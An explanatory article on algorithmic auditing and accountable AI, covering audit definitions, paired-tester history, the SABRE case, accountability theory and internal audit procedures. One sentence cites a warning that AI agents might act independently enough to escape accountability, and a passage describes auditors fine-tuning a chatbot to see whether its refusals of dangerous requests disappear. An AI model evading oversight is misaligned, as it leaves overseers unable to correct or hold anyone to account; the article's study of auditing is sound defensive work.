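# Algorithmic auditing and accountable AI

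## What is an algorithmic audit, and where did the practice come from?

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is a systematic check of an automated system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, so that others can hold someone to account for what the system does. The systems range from simple scoring formulas to large language models. They rank job applicants, order search results, flag welfare claims and answer medical questions, and the people they affect can rarely see how they work. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultants and companies' own staff all carry out audits. Accountable AI is the wider aim of having identifiable people or organisations explain what an AI system does and face consequences when it does wrong.

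Algorithmic auditing draws on two older practices. Financial auditors inspect a company's books, which the company has to open to them. To detect discrimination, social scientists have sent matched testers to landlords and employers who didn't know they were being tested. Most early algorithmic audits followed the social scientists' method, while those that companies commission are more like financial audits.

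### Two definitions

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target via an evaluation of articulated expectations", with accountability as its explicit or implicit goal.

- **Independent** means that the auditors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though both may draw a salary from the same company.
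- **An identified target** is a concrete, named thing such as a product, a model or a dataset. An open-source stand-in will do when the product is closed: one audit of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source code underneath it. A toy model that researchers train to illustrate a point does not qualify.
- **Articulated expectations** can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should reach at least 80% of the highest group's.
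- **Accountability** means that the findings should inform some judgement with consequences. A paper on fairness in the abstract is therefore not an audit.

The other definition comes from *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), a book by eleven scholars, lawyers and policy specialists writing as the Marquand House Collective. It defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims people make about an AI system, or of the expectations or standards that apply to it (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). This definition doesn't require independence or accountability, so a product team's thorough test of its own work would count as an audit. Diakopoulos would rather call such a test an evaluation or an assurance exercise.

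Even the book's contributors do not all use the word so broadly. One of them, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes AI audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) as a way to infer how a system works without direct access to its internals. Much of what consultancies sell as audits would not fit that description. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) had already observed that people had come to use the term for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In legislation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

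Birhane's definition is more useful for accountability because it excludes cases where a system's builders are its only judges. It also helps distinguish audits from four related activities. The examples below all use an imaginary program that ranks job applicants.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A systematic assessment against stated expectations, so that others can hold someone to account | A researcher submits matched applications from men and women and publishes the difference in ranking |
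| Evaluation | Any measurement of how a system performs, for any purpose | The developers measure how often the program agrees with experienced recruiters |
| Impact assessment | A forecast of whom a system may affect and how, usually by the organisation that plans to use it | Before buying the program, a city lists the applicants it might disadvantage |
| Assurance | A professional's stated level of confidence that a claim is correct | An accountancy firm signs an opinion on the vendor's published selection rates |
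| Certification | A body's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | A certification body issues the vendor a certificate for its quality procedures |

In practice these overlap. An audit nearly always includes evaluations, and *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) treats certification as a way to document the confidence that an audit has produced.

### Who does the audit, and what they can see

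*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines.

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. Amazon, for example, dropped a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The story made headlines in 2018, which was unusual because companies seldom publish the results of their own audits.

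In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer examines an organization it does business with. The candidate-screening company pymetrics, for example, hired the researchers Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who examined its code, tested the system on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. The company marketed the study as a "third-party audit", but many researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded it and that several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

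Third-party auditors have no such tie. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The 2016 analysis set off a long dispute over what counts as a fair score.

Birhane and colleagues use only two labels, depending on whether the auditor has a contractual relationship with the target. Auditors who do, including hired firms, are "internal." This definition covers the "independent auditors" whom large online platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. So a claim that an audit was independent may mean only that the auditors did not build the system.

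Auditors tend to have less access when they are independent of the organization they audit. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditors said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors.

An auditor's access to a model can range from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) in its definition of white-box access. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to refuse dangerous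 requests, a black-box auditor can send it thousands of them and count the refusals. A white-box auditor can also retrain it slightly and see whether the refusals disappear.

Some writers use "white-box" to include the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues put data, source code and documentation in a separate category.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any audit of a trained model should have at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence about the particular system. They add that software is easier to test this way than people are. An auditor can repeatedly submit the same application to a program with one detail changed, but a human recruiter would not review so many near-identical applications.

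### Testers, landlords and employers

Auditors of human decisions had to work around that problem. Vecchione and colleagues trace their methods to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Civil rights statutes did not yet protect the people who faced it, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required evidence. Sometimes they discussed their findings face to face with the businesses they had audited.

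The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method nationwide in the spring of 1977, when about 300 Black and 300 white testers visited estate agents and rental offices in 40 metropolitan areas. The organisers matched them in pairs by sex, age, general appearance, income and family size. Both members of a pair asked for the same housing, and each filled in a standard form before they could discuss their visits. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) called the procedure an audit and the testers auditors. The testers completed 3,264 audits.

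In 40% of the rental audits, the agent volunteered the same number of available apartments to both testers. The white tester heard of more in 42% and the Black tester in 18%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net difference of 24 points and cancels out differences due to luck, such as when someone rented an apartment between the two visits. On a broader index of housing availability, Wienk and colleagues put discrimination at 27% in the rental market and 15% in sales. At the rental rate, a Black applicant who visited four agents had a 72% chance of meeting discrimination at least once. The method was still in use in 2012, when a study for HUD ran 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

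Human testers always differ in more than skin colour, however carefully the organisers match them. Researchers therefore turned to written applications, where they control every word. In one experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés to each of more than 1,300 employers' newspaper job advertisements, varying the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

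Résumé studies gave researchers more control, but they cover only one moment in a longer process, and discrimination can enter before or after it. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. An audit of an algorithm has the same limit if it tests the program's ranking but not what the manager does with it.

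### The airline that ranked its own flights first

The standard early case of an audited algorithm is SABRE, the booking system American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and began choosing sorting criteria that favoured the company's own flights, which they called "screen science". As Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*, the top result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

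The bias mattered because agents had little choice of system. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported that in many metropolitan markets a single system, usually American's Sabre or United's Apollo, accounted for more than 70% of booked revenue. Rival airlines compiled records of the skewed results, records that Penn Engineering counts among the earliest known AI audits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system.

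In 1984 the Board adopted rules against biased flight displays. They required operators of booking systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight each criterion carried. A federal appeals court upheld the rules the next year. They had governed booking systems for twenty years when the government moved to deregulate (Federal Register, 2004). The rivals' evidence could change the ranking only through a regulator with the power to act on it.

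### From a proposal to a field

Sandvig and colleagues opened their 2014 paper with SABRE and proposed "algorithm audits" of internet platforms. They had the discrimination studies in mind, but those studies had a different kind of target. The housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google, whose market share was as high as 98% in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues argued that such audits would resemble investigative reporting more than a survey, and that powerful companies would fight them. They sketched five research designs, from reading the code to recruiting volunteers as testers, and admitted that some of these stretched the meaning of "audit".

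The practice took off in the years after ProPublica's 2016 analysis. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Birhane and colleagues credit the paper with helping to establish algorithmic auditing as a field of enquiry. They searched mainly computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and found 341 academic papers, including commentary on auditing as well as audits themselves. Among the studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability", which suggests that many academic auditors were measuring a problem without saying who should be held responsible for it.

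The most complete census of people involved in algorithmic auditing dates from 2022, when Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations who carried out audits or did work directly related to them. They interviewed ten leading figures and surveyed contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied to the survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Of those 56, 12 described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party.

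The replies show that auditors lack common methods. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Over three-quarters checked a system's accuracy and fairness or the quality of its training data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. When asked for a link to their work, seven of 43 auditors supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

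The survey had only 152 respondents, and some of these percentages are based on just 43 answers. Ninety respondents were in the United States, and Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT.

In 2022, 75% of survey respondents called regulation of AI audits "not or barely present". New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and other laws have followed. Birhane and colleagues note that large consultancies such as Deloitte, McKinsey and Accenture now offer audit services alongside the specialist firms. Auditors now also test general-purpose chatbots. In a study presented in 2026, Metaxa's group asked systems including ChatGPT and Claude about abortion law and checked thousands of answers against the law of each US state. About 78% of the answers were accurate on average, but accuracy was 99% for Vermont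 and 44% for North Dakota, and it was generally lower where the law was more restrictive.

Legislators have begun to write their own definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a bill that, as it stood in July 2026, defined an "AI auditor" as someone who conducts a "covered audit" on behalf of a third party. A covered audit either verified that a system complied with state law or assessed it against an official "advanced safety standard". ProPublica's investigation and the rival airlines' records of SABRE's rankings would probably not have qualified as covered audits.

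## What does it mean for AI to be accountable?

An audit cannot hold anyone to account by itself, even if it is flawless. As Diakopoulos points out, an audit produces information that someone else has to understand and act on. Many writers on AI have turned to political science to work out who that is and what powers they need.

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I had the property holders of England declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Today people mostly use the word for the reverse, citizens calling the authorities to account. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, tells this history and complains that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a particular official or agency was accountable.

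### An actor and a forum

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor must answer. A forum might be a manager, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The relationship works in four steps:

1. The actor has a duty to tell the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
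2. The forum can ask questions, both about the information and about the conduct itself.
3. The forum can pass judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences.

The duty to give an account can be legal, informal, as with a press conference, or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The actor has to feel bound by it and address a particular forum, so releasing information to the general public does not count.

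Scholars have disagreed about whether the fourth step is necessary. Bovens thinks it is, because without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would rule out ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Bad publicity can also be a consequence, as it was for Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career it destroyed. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. An AI auditor with no power to punish can therefore still contribute to accountability if someone with that power is paying attention.

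### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan because a model it licenses from a software vendor gave her a low score. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) uses a similar example, in which the bank is the actor (the party that must answer for the decision) and the customer is the forum (the party it must answer to). The customer suspects that the model relies on discriminatory data, asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. This process can fail in more ways when a vendor supplies the model.

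| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the actor | The bank answers to Ana for the refusal | The bank and the vendor each say the other is responsible |
| Explanation and justification | The bank says which facts lowered her score and why they are good grounds for refusing her | The bank doesn't know, because the vendor keeps the model secret |
| Questions | Ana corrects a wrong figure or raises something the model left out | The staff she reaches cannot change the inputs or override the score |
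| Judgement | Someone decides whether the refusal was fair | Ana sees only her own case and cannot compare it with other people's |
| Consequences | The bank reconsiders, compensates her or stops using the model | Ana's only sanction is to try another bank, which may use the same vendor |

Asking questions achieves little if nobody can act on the answers. A human loan officer can take an unexpected fact into account, but a computer can only process the kinds of data it has the means to receive, as *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes.

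*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a real case in which accountability failed because no explanation was available. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm based on their pupils' progress in standardised tests, and used the ratings to decide dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated the ratings. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

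The Houston teachers needed a court, and Ana may need a forum with more power than she has. A regulator, for example, may be able to demand the bank's records and compare thousands of applicants. But more forums bring more standards. Bovens lists five kinds of forum that public bodies face (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and calls having to answer to them all the "problem of many eyes". A regulator could be satisfied with the bank's overall approval rates while a court finds Ana's own refusal unlawful.

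### Transparency, responsibility and liability

People often use "transparency" to mean accountability. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information. But publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it, or the publisher to answer questions, and it may not even inform people. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, recalls that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

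Accountability requires someone else to ask the questions, whereas responsibility can be a private matter of conscience. On one prominent view, which Lechterman describes, people can be accountable only for things they are responsible for. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds instead that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done, even if they are not responsible for it. On her view, the bank may owe Ana an answer for the vendor's model even if no one at the bank did anything wrong.

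*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. The bank could settle with Ana without ever explaining the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on liability leaves out much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

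Accountability can also mean a virtue, which a bank has if it welcomes scrutiny and puts its mistakes right. Bovens's four steps describe accountability as a mechanism, which can bind even a bank that resents every question. People can easily misunderstand each other if they do not say which sense they mean, or who is accountable to whom. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the vendor may be fully accountable to the bank under their contract but not at all to Ana.

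In Bovens's model the actor gives its account after the fact, so he classes consulting the public beforehand as participation rather than accountability. He admits that the two are hard to separate, because officials who expect awkward questions often change their plans in advance. Novelli and colleagues distinguish reactive accountability, which begins once something has happened, from proactive accountability, which sets requirements beforehand. They find that the EU's AI Act relies mostly on the proactive kind. If a bank tests a model before using it, the testing is proactive, but it fits Bovens's definition only if the bank has to justify the results to someone who can object.

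### Four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers that let people avoid answering for harm involving computers: "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, ownership without liability, and the problem of many hands. The Ethics Unwrapped teaching case *Therac-25* applies them to a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have revised the list for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

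In 1996, when programmers described bugs as a natural hazard of any large system, they were often just making an excuse. The claim is more plausible for machine learning, which is statistical and always makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say that it is working as promised. If its accuracy falls once hospitals start using it, they can call the drop a bug. Either way, nobody is held accountable for the missed tumour, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

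The first of those excuses makes the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues say that Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS reoffending score, made a similar scapegoat of mathematics. When ProPublica reported that the score was biased, Northpointe replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one under which the score showed no bias. The incompatibility is real, but the company still had to choose a definition, and it could have explained its choice.

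Companies can also blame the nearest human, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. According to an essay on AIhub, such people also continually correct the system's errors, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. At Ana's bank, the clerk who signs the refusals could be in this position.

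Ownership without liability means that software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of AI systems cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. The property right that protects the vendor's profits therefore also lets the vendor withhold the evidence Ana would need.

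### When no firm controls the whole

Bovens also found the last barrier, many hands, in government, where so many officials handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with this: it can hold answerable the organisation as a single body, the person at the top, or any member, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Judging individuals by their contribution is the fairest, but courts and regulators often choose the organisation so that they don't have to work out which official did what.

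That works for a bank that built its own model, but less well when the system comes from a supply chain. Ana's vendor may have adapted a model that a large technology company trained for general use, on data that other firms collected. Cooper and colleagues point out that a reused model can carry over skewed data, or stand-ins for characteristics such as race, and that firms further down the chain may have no opportunity to check. If the original developer never specified what the model was suitable for, some of the blame may belong to that developer, though many people contributed to the original model too.

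Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace such harms, though doing so is difficult. They recommend audits at each stage of development instead of a single check at the end. Diakopoulos adds that an auditor may need access to several companies, because the firm that deploys a system often relies on another firm's model.

They also favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if no one proves fault. This moves the cost of bad luck away from victims and gives companies a reason to take more care. Under this rule, Ana would get compensation more easily than she would get an explanation.

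These barriers depend partly on what a profession will excuse. Many computer scientists developed training methods to correct for biased data rather than dismiss discrimination by their models as an unavoidable error. Cooper and colleagues see this as evidence that such excuses can become less acceptable.

### The responsibility gap

The barriers make it hard to find the responsible person. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, there may be no such person.

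One argument starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

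Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error while in use. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

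One reply is that people can be responsible for a learning system without controlling each movement of the lift, because they decide whether to install it, what limits to set and how closely to watch it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without advertising their dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not lead to a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself observes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

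Matthias's argument is also about blame, which accountability does not always require. On Nissenbaum's view, the bank can owe Ana an explanation even if nobody there is at fault. The responsibility gap is narrower still if the vendor trains the credit model once and then leaves it unchanged, because the vendor can test the exact version the bank uses. But Matthias's point about prediction still matters, because if no one can say why the model scored Ana as it did, the bank can justify using the model but cannot fully explain why it refused her.

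### Three definitions of accountable AI

Scholars have adapted Bovens's model to AI in several ways. For *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, selected 93 core ones and sorted their arguments by Bovens's elements. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of the legal case over a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, quotes Wieringa's definition of an accountability relationship as one "where the topic of explanation and/or justification is an algorithmic system". Under this definition, the parties discuss the algorithm, which need not be a party itself.

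Novelli and colleagues set three conditions for accountability. The actor has to recognise the authority of the forum it answers to, the forum has to be able to question the actor, and the arrangement has to limit the actor's power. They also list seven things to specify: the context, the tasks, the actor, the forum, the standards, the process and the consequences.

Novelli and colleagues also separate four goals a law might have: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. For bank loans, a law aimed at compliance would set the standards a credit model must meet. One aimed at reporting would give Ana a right to an explanation, one aimed at oversight would give someone the power to inspect the bank, and one aimed at enforcement would set fines or compensation. They argue that lawmakers usually favour some of these goals, and that a vague appeal to accountability hides the choice.

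Kun draws accountability as a diagram of seven states:

1. Someone delegates a task to an AI.
2. The forum asks for an explanation.
3. It receives a response.
4. The two sides debate.
5. The forum passes judgement.
6. It imposes a sanction.
7. The developers update the AI.

The process can loop back if the forum needs more information, or skip ahead if a question alone prompts an update. Kun calls the diagram a Markov chain, a model in which each move between states has a probability. He does not estimate the probabilities, so in practice it is a flow chart. His main addition to Bovens is the update at the end, because he sees improving future conduct as the purpose of judging past conduct.

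The diagram is useful for spotting missing steps. Kun applies it to the audit that pymetrics paid for and finds no debate state, because the auditors reached their judgement without the company. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors published, and publication was the only sanction. Kun still presents the case as accountability done well, which seems generous given that the company faced no forum with the power to do more than publish.

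None of these definitions provides a standard for judging the bank. Lechterman argues that accountability is mainly for checking conduct against principles that people have already settled. A credit model might have well-meaning designers, widen access to loans and reduce defaults, and still treat some applicants unfairly. Whether Ana has a complaint then depends on how much weight the forum gives to intentions, actions and results. Having many standards doesn't help either. By one count in 2019, 84 initiatives had set out ethical principles for AI, and Lechterman warns that companies can choose whichever principles burden them least.

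### Can an AI itself be accountable?

Kun's definition leaves it unclear who has to answer. In some passages the forum questions and sanctions the AI, and in others it questions "a responsible party" about the AI.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an AI can be accountable. According to Lechterman, they hold that an AI, like an animal, lacks the mental states that responsibility requires, but that people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

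Cooper and colleagues argue that only people and institutions can bear moral blame, and that the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" draws attention away from the algorithms' developers, owners and operators.

A chatbot can take part in some of Bovens's steps. It can produce an explanation and respond to questions, and a forum can judge its answers, although the explanation may not match how the system reached its output. Consequences are harder to apply. Much of the point of holding officials to account is that those who fear losing their jobs behave differently in advance. Deleting a credit model prevents further harm, much as replacing a faulty brake does, but the loss falls on the vendor, so the vendor is the party with a reason to be careful next time. The case for treating people and firms as the accountable parties is therefore stronger, at least for systems like the one that scored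 Ana.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, complicate accountability. Kun cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI can act with considerable independence, even without consciousness or feelings, and might become powerful enough to escape accountability. He also cites Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Lechterman points out that delegating a task always means giving up some control, and that if designers and operators cannot hold an AI accountable, nobody else realistically can.

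AI agents could fit into accountability relationships much as civil servants do in Bovens's description of government. Civil servants answer to a minister, who answers to parliament, so the minister is the forum in the first relationship and the actor in the second. The bank could likewise demand records and explanations from an agent that gathers Ana's documents, consults the vendor's model and sends the refusal. The bank would still have to answer to Ana, and blaming the agent would be no better an excuse than blaming the computer.

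### What official texts mean by the word

Official definitions of accountability tend to name the actor but omit some of the other elements. Under the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, the organisations and individuals who develop or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning, according to their roles and the context. The principle does not specify a forum to which they must answer or any consequences they could face.

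In its glossary, the European Commission's expert group on AI says that accountable people must be able to explain their aims, motivations and reasons, although accountability may "fall short of legal consequences". Bovens' definition allows for this because it accepts informal consequences, but it still requires consequences of some kind.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes the organisation in control of personal data responsible for following principles such as fairness and accuracy, and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them. Ana's bank would therefore need evidence ready before she complained. The article doesn't mention questions or penalties, but other parts of the law provide for both, and regulators can impose fines. Novelli and colleagues also point to Articles 21 and 22, which protect people's right to object to automated decisions.

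The *AI Accountability Policy Report*, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in March 2024, comes closest to Bovens's concept of accountability. It describes accountability as a chain that runs from information about a system, through independent evaluation, to consequences such as liability and regulation. But the report only makes recommendations and does not legally require any company to explain itself.

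## What happens in an audit, step by step?

When the auditee cooperates, auditors can start work before a system has affected anyone. They can interview the engineers, read the design documents and test versions that the public will never use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for audits of this kind, in which a team of employees examines a product that their colleagues are building. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. Much of the method comes from aerospace and medical devices, where manufacturers have to document how they anticipated failures, and the paper describes the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

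### The five stages of an internal audit

The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, or SMACTR for short. "Artifacts" here are mostly documents.

| Stage | Main documents | Decision they inform |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | From the product team, the product's requirements and the principles it should meet; from the auditors, an ethical review and a social impact assessment | Which possible harms to investigate |
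| Mapping | A list of who contributed what, interview notes and a first failure analysis | Which risks to test first |
| Artifact collection | From the product team, model cards and datasheets; from the auditors, a checklist of what should exist | Whether the audit can go ahead, and where to test |
| Testing | From the auditors, test results and a chart that ranks the risks | Which failures matter most |
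| Reflection | From both teams, a plan to reduce the risks; from the auditors, a final report | Whether to launch, change or abandon the product |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other a tool that screens families for possible child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors ask whom the software will affect, look at how similar products have turned out, and bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. They hardly touch the software itself at this stage. A mistake in the photo booth will annoy or exclude a customer, whereas one in the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

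The auditors then find out who made which decisions and interview those people. An engineer may have decided that the screening tool should raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer cases, without anyone noticing that this was a value judgment. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For example, the smile detector might not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where it is customary to keep a straight face in formal photographs. Auditors in other industries compile a similar list, called a risk register, by asking the product team at each step what could go wrong.

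The auditors next collect documents about the model and its data. A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intend it for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its creators collected it. The datasheet for the smile detector's training photographs shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives the auditors a reason to test the detector on older faces. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to write it.

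In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They test the smile detector with images chosen to confuse it, and the screening tool with invented family profiles that vary in details associated with race or poverty. They rank each failure by how likely and severe it is.

Finally, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger, and then launch it. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. Either way, the documents go into a "design history file", which someone could later use to work out who decided what.

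Both cases are invented. Raji and colleagues leave some of the hardest decisions to the organisation, such as which systems need an audit and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, so an audit can turn into reputation management. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which grades audit frameworks, credits SMACTR with a repeatable workflow but finds that no existing framework properly connects audits with both an organisation's governance and data from its running systems.

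Outside auditors can work in a similar way if the organisation cooperates. *Access Denied* (2025) cites a team that worked with a hospital to audit a model for assigning patients to health programmes, and could both measure and correct the racial discrimination it found. Without cooperation, outsiders can do little of the mapping and collection in the middle of the procedure. In place of those stages, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside study based on part of the platform's code, lists the points where its investigation could go no further.

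### The company, the model and the application

The photo booth has one model with one purpose, but a large language model may end up in thousands of products that its developer has never seen. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three separate audits.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditors check whether its procedures would catch the relevant risks, record the model's development in chronological order and establish who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, premises and internal documents. Their full report goes to the company's management and usually stays private, though regulators and the firms that build on the model may receive parts of it.

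A model audit happens after initial training and before release. Since nobody knows every future use of the model, the auditors test characteristics that matter for many uses, such as performance on varied tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract personal data. The developer uses the results to decide what to retrain and which uses to forbid in its licences.

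An application audit examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and tracks the product's effects over time, so it has to continue after launch.

Passing one of these audits is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. Suppose a city housing office builds a chatbot for tenants on an existing model. A governance audit may confirm that the developer tests its models carefully, and a model audit may confirm that this one rarely invents facts, but the chatbot will still mislead tenants if the office has loaded it with last year's rent rules. A good result for the chatbot would also be weak evidence that the same model is safe in a medical product.

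Mökander and colleagues therefore want each audit to use the results of the others. For instance, a problem in a model can point to a problem in the company. After *Gender Shades* came out, the vendors quickly improved their face-analysis programs, which suggests that they could have found and fixed the errors earlier with better risk management.

The scheme leaves out governance audits of the many organisations that build applications, because Mökander and colleagues think these would be too difficult. In the housing example, nobody would routinely check how the office keeps its rules up to date.

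### Failures between the parts

Separate checks can also miss failures in how parts work together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Aerospace has dedicated audits for such connections. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) looked for equivalent audits in AI, and selected 58 documents from 4,259 search results about audits that covered more than the model.

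They sort the connections into three kinds and use a hospital to illustrate each. Patient records may reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format, even though the records system and the model both work. Doctors may use the model's recommendations in ways its designers did not expect. And a commercial language model may summarise records for a second model that predicts risk, so that an omission in the summary causes an error in the prediction.

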